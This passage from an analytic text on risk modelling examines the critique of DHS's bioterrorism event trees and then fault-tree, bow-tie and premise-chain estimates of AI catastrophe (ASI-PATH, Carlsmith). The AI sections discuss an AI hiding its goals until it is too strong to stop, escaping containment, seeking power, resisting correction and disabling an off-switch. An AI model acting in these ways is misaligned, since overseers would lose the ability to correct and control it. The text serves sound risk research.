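DHS then divided every result by the total, so the agents' risks added up to 1. The committee objected that if better defences cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would change. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that senior officials had asked for relative risks and that undoing the division would be easy. But the shares add up to 1 however many kinds of attack are left out, so readers can't tell from them how large the missing part might be.

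### Why the committee rejected fixed probabilities

The committee argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists, unlike storms, observe defences and choose their methods and targets accordingly. If scientists discovered that one agent was far more or less harmful than they had thought, the assessment's estimate of deaths would change, but its probability that attackers would choose that agent would not.

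The committee also criticised the use of a constant rate of attack. The model allowed for repeated attacks, each with the same chance of success, q, until the government stopped them. Once one attack has succeeded, the expected total number of successful attacks is 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/(1 − q). With q at 0.9, the committee's illustrative value, the total is 10. The formula in the 2006 assessment gave 1.25, and a replacement from Battelle gave 91. DHS admitted to only one mathematical mistake in the assessment, and said it had not affected the results.

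The committee thought that even the correct formula would have been of little use, because the country would change its defences after a first attack, as it did after September 2001. That change would make almost every probability in the tree out of date.

A third objection was that the ranges were unnecessary. If an expert thinks the probability of a branch is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, entering 20 per cent gives the same overall distribution of deaths. Single figures would not produce the band of risk curves that Kaplan and Garrick had recommended, but the committee found that DHS made no meaningful use of the band.

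### Two plants and an attacker who switches

Suppose saboteurs attack one of a company's two plants, North or South, once every ten years. Half of the attacks on either plant succeed, and a successful attack kills 100 people at North or 80 at South. Experts expect the saboteurs to choose North four times in five. The company can put all its new guards at North, which cuts an attacker's chance of success there to 10 per cent, or divide them between the plants, which cuts it to 25 per cent at both.

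The table compares the experts' fixed probabilities with an attacker who always picks the plant where he expects to kill more people.

| Defence | Expected deaths a year, fixed probabilities | Expected deaths a year, attacker who switches |
|---|---|---|
| No new guards | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| All guards at North | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Guards at both plants | 2.4 | 2.5 |

With fixed probabilities, guarding only North appears to save 3.2 lives a year. If the attacker moves to South, it saves only 1.0, so switching removes more than two thirds of the gain. The fixed probabilities also lead the company to choose the wrong defence, because they make guarding North look best when dividing the guards is much better against an attacker who switches.

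Without new guards, the two methods give almost the same total. Experts can therefore estimate the frequency of a deliberate attack reasonably well under today's defences and still badly misjudge what a new defence would achieve. In the notation used for the cooled vessel, the yearly frequency of attacks on a target (f) depends on the chance that the barriers fail (c), both at that target and at every other target. The same problem arises when models of AI-assisted cyber attacks count attackers and attempts.

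Fixed probabilities can also make a defence look worse than it is. If guards at North persuaded the saboteurs to give up altogether, expected deaths would fall to zero, not 1.6. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, allows for a milder benefit, that attackers who must spread their efforts over more options may give the government more chances to catch them.

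The committee cited the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 as an example of attackers seeking out a weak point. By its account, the terrorists checked in the bomb in Malta, where security was light, and the Frankfurt and London airports did not inspect the bag because each assumed that Malta had done so. One case can't show how often attackers do this, but an estimate based on security at London alone would have missed this route.

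### The proposed remedies and what they need

The committee offered several ways to calculate the attackers' choices instead of treating them as inputs. One was to turn the event tree into a decision tree, in which the analyst assumes that the attackers always choose the branch with the greatest expected damage. Random events keep their probabilities, and so do the government's actions, because the attackers are unsure what the government will do. The tree no longer needs stages for the frequency of attacks or for repeated attacks. The analyst must estimate the damage at the end of each branch and know what the attackers want to achieve.

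A second proposal had three steps. The government chooses investments that are too large to hide, the attackers observe them and choose the most damaging attack they can afford, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The government picks the investments for which the worst attack does the least damage after this response. This requires estimates of the damage each attack would do against each defence and of how much each response would help, along with the budgets and technical limits of both sides. The right-hand column of the table shows a small version without the response step. It gives the damage from the worst attack against each defence, and the company picks the defence with the lowest figure.

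The committee also described a game theory method that allows for uncertainty about the damage. The analyst sets a range of damage for each combination of defence and attack, draws many possible tables of results from these ranges, solves the game for each table, and counts how often each choice comes out best. This way, the analysis still considers attacks that are almost as harmful as the worst one. The committee recommended testing any of these models with red teams, groups who play the attackers and can reveal options the modellers overlooked.

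All these methods assume that the modeller has listed all the attacker's options, and omissions can matter more as defences improve. Suppose the company also has an East plant that the model omits, where half of attempts succeed and a successful attack kills 60 people, so each attempt causes 30 expected deaths. While North is unguarded, the omission makes no difference, because the attacker prefers North, where an attempt causes 50 expected deaths. Once the company divides its guards between North and South, an attempt causes only 25 expected deaths at North and 20 at South. The attacker then chooses East, and the true expected toll is 3.0 deaths a year instead of the 2.5 that the model predicts.

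### Risk given an attempt

None of these models produces a frequency of attacks. The committee preferred to compare biological, chemical and radioactive threats by estimating the consequences if an attack occurs, adding its likelihood only where possible. A nuclear plant's design-basis threat likewise lets engineers plan for an attack without estimating how often one will occur.

Such an estimate can still support a decision. Against an attacker who switches, dividing the guards between North and South reduces the expected deaths from 50 to 25 per attempt. If the company considers the guards worth their cost when they save at least one life a year, it only has to judge whether attempts will come at least once every 25 years on average, which is easier than judging whether the true rate is once in eight years or once in twelve.

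The drawback is that deaths per attempt cannot be added to deaths per year from equipment failures and outages, so a total for all causes still requires an estimate of attack attempts per year.

### The defence of event trees

DHS rejected the claim that its assessment had ignored intelligent adversaries. It said the intelligence analysts had considered the attackers' aims and decisions before giving probabilities. It also doubted that terrorists could find the most damaging attack, since even the government's models could not always predict an attack's consequences. A realistic decision model would need data on what the attackers believe an attack will achieve, and DHS said no such data existed.

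This is a good objection to using the committee's models for prediction, but a weaker one to using them for planning. If the damage estimates are correct and the list includes every option, an attacker who chooses badly will do less harm than the model's worst case. The committee called its three-step model very conservative for this reason. However, a government that plans for the worst case may spend heavily on defending against attacks that nobody would attempt.

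DHS commissioned two risk researchers, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to consult other specialists. The experts they listed included John Garrick, who had helped to define risk as a set of scenarios in 1981. DHS concluded from the consultation that specialists disagreed about using event trees for terrorism, and that the committee had gone too far in rejecting the method. It added that a simpler analysis it had run alongside the tree confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because both methods could rest on the same mistaken assumptions about attackers.

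Ezell, Bennett and colleagues developed the defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from storms or machinery in this respect. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS.

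Their argument does show that an event tree can represent attackers who respond to defences. Experts could say that attackers will always choose South if the company guards only North, and the tree would then give the correct 4.0 deaths a year. But the experts would have to supply new probabilities for each combination of defences. If the government could buy or not buy each of ten defences, there would be 1,024 combinations, and the experts would need to think through the attackers' options in each one.

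Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do, so they may learn something the experts do not know. Gerald Brown also had an interest in the dispute, since he had served on the committee and helped develop its three-step model.

Analysts may still be able to give a probability to a human decision. Paté-Cornell argues that they can use informed judgement where statistics are lacking, such as for a revolution in a country that has been stable so far. She adds that experts may be biased or unaware of what they do not know, and that it is best to consult them only on matters where they have real experience. Few people have real experience of planning a large terrorist attack.

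### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many American assessments of terrorism used a shorter calculation, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this formula can misdirect spending on defence. One of his objections was that it leaves out correlations between the three terms, and that this omission can reverse the ranking of risks.

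Suppose the alarm at one site is broken in half the years, and attackers who watch the site strike only in those years and always succeed. An analyst who estimates the terms separately enters a threat of 0.5, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a loss of 100, and gets a risk of 25. The true figure is 50. At a second site, attacks occur in 60 per cent of years and succeed 60 per cent of the time whatever the attackers know, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.6 × 100, or 36. The analyst would rank the second site higher, although the first is more dangerous.

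The multiplication is sound if vulnerability means the chance of success when an attack actually happens, which is 1 at the first site. But an engineer who inspects the alarm on ordinary days will estimate 0.5. Cox preferred models with two levels. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reported that the defender in these models predicts the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing which defence to use.

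### After the review

DHS promised in 2008 to include every "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendation in later editions. It had already made some changes for the 2008 assessment and planned to examine other models of attackers' decisions from fiscal year 2009. The 2008 edition still reported relative risks, using a revised method that DHS said it had developed with a committee member.

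Not all critics wanted DHS to model a more capable attacker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, called the DHS process a significant computational advance but said it concentrated on vulnerabilities and high-consequence scenarios, with little attention to what real adversaries intend or can do. A model that assumes attackers always choose the most damaging option would give even more weight to high-consequence scenarios and even less to adversaries' actual intentions and abilities.

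Analysts have continued to use event trees for terrorism. *Application of Event Tree Analysis to Explosive Terrorism Risk* (Hawkins, Zeleznik and colleagues, 2017) covers attacks with explosives and includes the choice of target in each scenario.

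## ASI-PATH: fault trees for losing control of a superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents ASI-PATH, a fault tree model of catastrophe from an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that would be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Like the bioterrorism assessment, it includes an intelligent opponent, but the opponent is an AI rather than a human attacker. The paper, which a journal published in 2017, was an early attempt to apply fault trees to AI catastrophe. Barrett and Baum, who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, took the model's structure from the literature of the time, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They gave no probabilities and expected to revise the model as the field matured.

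### Six conditions under one AND gate

The top event requires five steps in order. People build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI goes through a takeoff, producing increasingly intelligent successors. The takeoff results in one or more ASIs. An ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough power to achieve "complete world domination". Finally, it uses that power to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

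Directly beneath the top event, an AND gate joins two branches. On one, the ASI gains the advantage, and on the other, its actions are unsafe. Each branch has three conditions, all of them necessary:

1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

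Only the second condition, the creation of a seed AI, is an initiating event in the usual sense. The first is an as yet unknown fact about technology, and the other four are barrier failures. The probability of catastrophe is the product of the six conditions' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, assigned probabilities to the conditions in the tree. They treated conditions 1, 2 and 6 as certain and based the other probabilities on a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI could hide its real goals until it is too strong to stop, while Goertzel expects it to give itself away when it is still weak. Goertzel is also more hopeful that people can teach an AI human values, and that superintelligent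 minds will converge on similar values by themselves.

| Condition | From Bostrom's arguments | From Goertzel's arguments | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The weights reflect which argument the three authors found more plausible on each point. They offered the figures as an illustration and thought 0.25 was probably too high, partly because people may never create a seed AI. They also warned that including other experts' positions could move the result to almost any value between 0 and 1.

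That warning applies to conditions already in the tree. Adding a seventh necessary condition could only lower the product. To include a catastrophe that happens some other way, the modeller would have to add a new branch and join it to the existing ones with an OR gate.

Changing one condition can also affect another. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement, such as disconnecting the AI from the internet, makes escape less likely but may prevent the AI from learning human values. Suppose confinement lowers the chance of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.6. Confinement then increases the overall risk, because the product of the two rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

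### Where people enter the tree

Besides building the seed AI, people in ASI-PATH can commit sabotage, at least by corrupting the AI's goals. Barrett and Baum list five reasons why people might fail to make an AI's goals safe: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. The adversary may be a rogue member of the research team, a competing team, a misguided governing body or another AI.

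An ASI may escape containment, or it may never be contained at all. Its developers might be unable to contain it, might expect containment not to work, or might want the ASI to gain a decisive advantage. In the last case, insiders deliberately leave the ASI uncontained, so it doesn't have to outwit anyone. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards could require containment, but note that a board might overlook a secret project.

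ASI-PATH's account of containment failure has no branch for a human saboteur. But someone who can corrupt an AI's goals may also be able to let it out, which would make sabotage a common cause of goal safety failure and containment failure. Suppose that, without sabotage, containment and goal safety each fail independently one time in ten, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of a saboteur who defeats both. The chance that both fail is then about 3 per cent, whereas a tree that includes the saboteur only under goal safety gives 1.2 per cent.

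### What the top event rules out

Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people. If the system never goes through a takeoff, ASI-PATH gives this disaster a probability of zero because its fault tree doesn't include it. This is an explicit limit on the model's scope. Barrett and Baum acknowledged that other AI scenarios could do great harm and said they chose the takeoff scenario because it had attracted so much attention.

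The tree also leaves out some disasters caused by superintelligence. A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), has a simpler fault tree in which people can also build an ASI directly, without a self-improving seed AI. It also discusses covert action by security agencies against dangerous ASI projects, and gives as a precedent the Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Barrett and Baum treat such attacks as a policy option with possible drawbacks, including giving projects more reason to hide. They do not include an attack as an initiating event, though one could damage a project's safeguards.

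World domination is a very high threshold for a catastrophe. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An AI with that much power might try to take over too early and fail, but still kill hundreds of millions of people. The chapter it summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, covers dangerous capabilities that could appear in AI systems well short of superintelligence. Any one of the chapter's scenarios could lead to disaster, so a fault tree would join them with OR gates.

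Barrett and Baum also assumed, without endorsing the view, that an ASI gaining a decisive advantage is not in itself a catastrophe. In their tree, people can lose control of their future without coming to great harm. The weighted figures from 2017 give a 51 per cent chance that an ASI gains the advantage and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. A model that used the same estimates but had loss of control as its top event would give a figure close to 51 per cent.

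### Catch-all branches and uncertain gates

ASI-PATH has catch-all branches for other kinds of seed AI, other routes to general intelligence, other ways of making goals safe, and other reasons why an attempt might fail. Each sits below one of the six conditions. "Other seed AI" allows for an unexpected design, but not for a catastrophe without any seed AI. Kaplan and Garrick proposed a broader "other" category for reactors, which covered every scenario that nobody had named.

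Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some parts of the tree fit together. One diagram divides the measures for making an AI's goals safe into those built in before takeoff and those taken during it. The built-in measures are safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and other measures. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one successful measure would be enough or all of them had to work, so they labelled two of the gates "AND/OR?".

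Any one measure gives full protection if the gate is an AND gate, but every measure must work if it is an OR gate. Suppose each built-in measure fails 30 per cent of the time, the measures taken during takeoff fail 40 per cent of the time, and all failures are independent.

| Gate joining the two groups | Gate joining the four built-in measures | Chance of unsafe goals |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.3 per cent |
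| AND | OR | 30 per cent |
| OR | AND | 40 per cent |
| OR | OR | 86 per cent |

The highest result is more than 260 times the lowest, although the failure rates are the same in both. Uncertainty about the rates can matter much less. If both gates are OR and each built-in measure's failure rate could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, the result ranges only from 75 to 92 per cent.

Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could give each combination of gates its own probability. If the combinations are equally likely, the average risk in this example is 39 per cent, but that figure is a poor guide to spending. If both gates are AND, perfecting one built-in measure removes the risk. If both are OR, doing so lowers the risk only from 86 to 79 per cent, and the money might be better spread over all the measures.

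The choice of gate also changes the effect of a catch-all branch. If nobody knows of any "other" built-in measure, an analyst might reasonably enter a failure rate of 100 per cent for it. Under an AND gate, this removes one of four protections and raises the chance that the whole built-in group fails from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent. Under an OR gate, the same entry makes the group's failure certain, because every measure has to work, including one that nobody has thought of.

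### What probability to give "other"

Kaplan and Garrick's method for estimating "other" needs a record of operation, and ASI-PATH has none because nobody has built a seed AI. In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum say that analysts without data or expert opinion can spread probability evenly over the possible values, but that the result is sensitive to the model's structure. For example, suppose an analyst divides probability evenly among the five ways an attempt at goal safety can fail, so that "other" gets one fifth. If she then splits adversaries into rogue employees, competing teams, governing bodies and other AIs, she has eight categories, and "other" falls to one eighth even though she has learned nothing new about unnamed failures.

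It may be better to report how much is unknown. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends reporting belief and plausibility as well as probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For example, suppose a six-sided die has one star, two blanks and three faces that nobody has seen. The belief that a star will come up is one in six, and the plausibility is four in six.

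If there is no evidence for or against unnamed failures, their belief is 0 and their plausibility is 1. Suppose the named failures make an AI's goals unsafe 40 per cent of the time, and any unnamed failure would also make them unsafe. The probability of unsafe goals is then between 40 and 100 per cent. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially when experts conflict, but they can serve as limits in this simple case. The range is too wide to be very useful, but it shows that 40 per cent is a minimum.

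An analyst can justify a narrower range only with relevant cases. Suppose engineers have recorded 200 failures of safety training in existing AI systems. One team lists the causes of the first 100, and another team finds that 8 of the remaining 100 have causes that are not on the list. If the named causes make goals unsafe 40 per cent of the time, adding unnamed causes in the same proportion raises the figure to about 43 per cent. An "other" branch of 3 or 4 percentage points would then be defensible for systems similar to those in the record, but little more than a guess for a superintelligence.

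### A bow-tie model with six threats

A bow-tie model places a fault tree to the left of a top event and an event tree to the right, so that one diagram shows both causes and consequences. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, applies this method to loss of control by 2070. It has six threats, each with a base probability and two or three preventive barriers. For each threat, the model multiplies the base probability by the chance that every barrier fails, and then adds up the six results. The central estimates are:

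| Threat | Base probability | Chance that all barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15 per cent | 10.8 per cent | 1.62 per cent |
| Power-seeking | 18 per cent | 11.0 per cent | 1.98 per cent |
| Deceptive alignment (an AI that only appears to share its developers' aims) | 20 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 2.70 per cent |
| Loss of corrigibility (an AI that no longer accepts correction) | 12 per cent | 12.4 per cent | 1.49 per cent |
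| Subverted off-switch | 14 per cent | 15.6 per cent | 2.18 per cent |
| Malicious misuse | 10 per cent | 24.8 per cent | 2.48 per cent |
| Sum | | | 12.4 per cent |

The ASI-PATH preprint reports a median of 12.8 per cent from 1,000 runs of the calculation with ranges in place of the central estimates. The inputs come from expert surveys, policy reports and other risk estimates, including one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. According to the notes, the failure rates of particular barriers are often inferred, as no source states them directly.

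A sum of probabilities is exact only if no two of the events can happen together. If the six paths were independent, the chance of at least one would be 11.8 per cent, so the error would be small. But the first five threats could easily belong to one scenario, in which an AI improves itself, deceives its developers, seeks power, resists correction and disables the off-switch. Adding their probabilities counts that scenario five times. In the extreme case, where the five less likely paths occur only when the most likely one does, the chance of at least one would be 2.7 per cent. ASI-PATH instead requires takeoff, failed containment and unsafe goals together for a single disaster, and multiplies their probabilities.

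The bow-tie model also assumes that barriers fail independently, which could make its result too low. If the barriers against each threat always failed together, as often as the most reliable of them fails, the sum would rise to about 38 per cent. Some correlation is likely, because the same alignment techniques appear as barriers against three threats, and so do the same limits on computing power.

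The consequences on the right-hand side have a similar problem. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* gives an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10, supposedly assuming that people have already lost control. However, its formula multiplies the score by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central estimates give a severity of about 14, which exceeds the maximum of 10 because the model adds six consequences that can occur at the same time.

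The stated 90 per cent interval for loss of control, 11.3 to 14.4 per cent, is far too narrow to reflect these problems. It is narrow because each input was varied independently, so high and low values mostly cancel out. The paper also reports a test that set all six base probabilities to their lowest values at once, which gave 8.2 per cent, and then to their highest, which gave 17.9 per cent. Both results fall outside the interval, even though the threats and barriers are unchanged.

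Malicious misuse is the second-largest contributor, at about a fifth of the sum. ASI-PATH gives it the lowest base probability because misuse requires human actors, which is a weak reason when so many people have access to AI. ASI-PATH also excludes misuse that does not lead to loss of control, so the group that designed the pathogen would still not be counted if its AI system obeyed every instruction.

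### Motive, capability and evasion

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the behaviour of existing AI models rather than a tree of future events. It scores each model on misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. As with an AND gate, the result is high only if all three factors are present. The result is meant for comparing models and is not a probability of disaster. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that risk reports from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI company Anthropic similarly treat the risk as a combination of means, motive and opportunity.

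The ASI-PATH fault trees exclude human misuse by design. A capable model with no harmful motive of its own gets a low score, even though an attacker could supply the motive. The attacker could also run the model where nobody monitors it, so its ability to evade monitoring would not matter.

The three approaches include the following causes:

| Cause | ASI-PATH | Bow-tie model | Three-factor score |
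|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursues harmful goals of its own | Only after a takeoff | Yes | Yes |
| People misuse AI | Only if it leads to an ASI catastrophe | Only if it leads to loss of control | No |
| People sabotage the AI or its safeguards | Yes, by corrupting its goals | Not as a separate threat | No |
| An outage, war or supplier's error | Only through a catch-all branch | No | No |

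"Loss of control" can mean events of very different severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees, two of which ASI-PATH excludes because its top event requires an AI that can dominate the world. "Deviation" covers harm too small or brief to count as a national-level event under US government criteria. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at high cost.

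Because of these differences, adding the bow-tie model's 2.5 per cent for misuse would not fill the gap in ASI-PATH. That figure is the chance that misuse causes people to lose control of an AI. It does not measure how often people will use an AI they do control to cause a catastrophe.

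## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and trees built from arguments

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced one of the estimates used as sources for the bow-tie model's inputs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he broke one argument for worrying about AI into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He got about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if many people survived.

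Carlsmith's premises concern "APS systems", which have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and its plans take account of what it could do with more power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) compared their estimates with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

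| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
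| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the premises. The early premises now look more likely than they did then. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes great advances in AI autonomy within a year. If the first two premises were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, the total would be 9.9 per cent.

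In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits. In February 2026, 59 people who work on AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who choose to work on a risk probably think it is larger than most other people do. Neither estimate is limited to catastrophes that satisfy the six premises.

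### One path to catastrophe

The initiating event in Carlsmith's chain is a deployed AI system seeking power that its designers did not intend it to have. The first three premises describe conditions that make this likely. The fifth is that people fail to stop it, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad the result would be. Like ASI-PATH, the argument puts all its conditions under one AND gate, but it does not require a rapid takeoff or a single dominant AI.

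Carlsmith noted that some power-seeking catastrophes would not satisfy all six premises. For instance, a dangerous system might escape before anyone decided to deploy it, or scientists might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He therefore called his estimates "lower bounds" even for power-seeking AI, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate covers only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking. In a footnote, he excludes harmful AI goals that do not lead to power-seeking, and scenarios that centre on something else, such as "ones where AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways". The estimate therefore leaves out the chance that a dictator uses obedient AI systems to take permanent control of the world.

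The omission does not bias the 5 per cent as an estimate of the risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI, but it makes the figure too low as an estimate of all existential risk from AI, unless the inputs are pessimistic enough to offset it.

If misuse creates a separate 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and the two paths are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. It would be 10 per cent if the two could never happen together, and 5 per cent if they always did.

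Carlsmith also tried low and high values for his premises, which gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. This range is wide enough to contain the corrected total, unlike the range for the cooled vessel. But adding the same misuse path would raise the bottom from 1 to 6 per cent and the top only from 40 to 43. Omitting that path therefore matters most to an optimist about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend), who might conclude without it that AI poses almost no existential risk.

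The paths may not be independent, either. One anonymous reviewer of the 2021 report objected that it neglected the correlation between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) gives a reason to expect one. Alignment techniques make AI more useful and attract investment, which speeds up its spread, and people with bad intentions can remove the safeguards or build their own systems from the same ideas.

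If better alignment halved the first risk to 2.5 per cent but raised the risk from misuse from 5 to 7 per cent, the total would fall only from 9.75 to 9.3 per cent. Carlsmith's chain would show the risk falling by half. Nielsen's argument doesn't establish how large the increase in misuse risk would be, and better alignment could also make AI systems more reliable at refusing dangerous requests.

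### Do long chains of premises push estimates down?

A separate criticism is that Carlsmith's figure is too low even for the path he described. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of breaking an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and concluding from the small product that the event is unlikely. People may be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. They may also fail to imagine a world where the earlier steps have already happened, and so treat the steps as less closely linked than they are.

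Soares (2021) applied this criticism to the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is very pessimistic about AI. A forecaster who cautiously gives every premise 50 per cent gets a 12.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from three premises but only 1.6 per cent from six. If she instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gave each 50 per cent, she would get a 98.4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

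Soares gave an example with three requirements for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Multiplying their illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that this result depends on the claim that survival needs all three. Humanity might, for instance, survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If it had a 40 per cent chance of surviving whenever at least one requirement failed, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5 to 53.5 per cent. A list of requirements for survival can exaggerate the risk by leaving out other ways to survive.

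The dispute is partly about whether an AND gate or an OR gate belongs at the top of the fault tree. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive because all six conditions must hold. It contrasts this with a 2022 essay by Soares, whose model is disjunctive because any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. Critics of the essay complained that it stated his beliefs without setting out a model that others could examine.

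Disjunctive models have their own bias, towards high estimates. A forecaster who is reluctant to put any route below 2 per cent, and who lists 20 independent routes, will arrive at a chance of catastrophe of at least 33 per cent. If some of the routes are the same story in different words, she is also double counting. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the ways humanity might survive and uses them to make rough estimates of the risk. This approach raises the same questions about which stories are missing and which overlap.

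Carlsmith's general answer was that some events require many things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating him should be tiny, and it would be a mistake to raise the estimate just because the description has several parts. In his view, a good model splits an argument into premises whose uncertainties are largely separate, and makes any shared cause a separate premise.

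Carlsmith had also tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again came to about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't affect the result, because he knew the first answer and made the versions consistent. Soares's estimate is more informative because he used the same three premises but gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a combined probability of 77 per cent. The number of premises therefore cannot explain the gap between their estimates, though it may have influenced Carlsmith's choice of figures. Most of the gap comes from their different views on how hard alignment is and whether people would respond competently.

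The superforecasters' answers provide a rough test for the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying their median figures for the six premises gives about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the 1 per cent they gave for all six together. The fallacy would produce such a gap, but so could ordinary disagreement among the forecasters, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products.

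Their low total also depends heavily on the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. They gave it only a 40 per cent chance, while Carlsmith, who regarded it as largely a question of ethics, gave it 95 per cent. Using his figure would more than double the product of their medians without changing the events they expect.

Forecasters sometimes correct for suspected biases after multiplying their probabilities, and the correction can change the estimate more than the probabilities do. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* is one example. Its writer first combined 11 claims into an estimate of 37.5 per cent, which he thought far too high. He cut it to 3.38 per cent to allow for biases and for factors the model did not capture, then raised the final figure to 17.42 per cent a year later. The first correction removed about nine tenths of the calculated risk, so the reasons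 for it explain the 3.38 per cent better than the 11 claims do.

Yudkowsky's criticism is separate from the problem that the estimate omits misuse. If the multiple-stage fallacy affected Carlsmith's estimate, better figures for the six premises would fix it, but they still wouldn't measure how likely misuse is. Both errors lower the estimate, so a critic who thinks 5 per cent is too low could easily correct one and believe he had corrected both.

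Carlsmith thought the six premises captured most of the risk from power-seeking AI. He told Soares that the scenarios the premises miss did not seem to account for anything close to half of it. If they made up half, the true figure would be about 10 per cent, not the 6 or 7 per cent he got by adding a point or two for them.

### Trees of the doom debate

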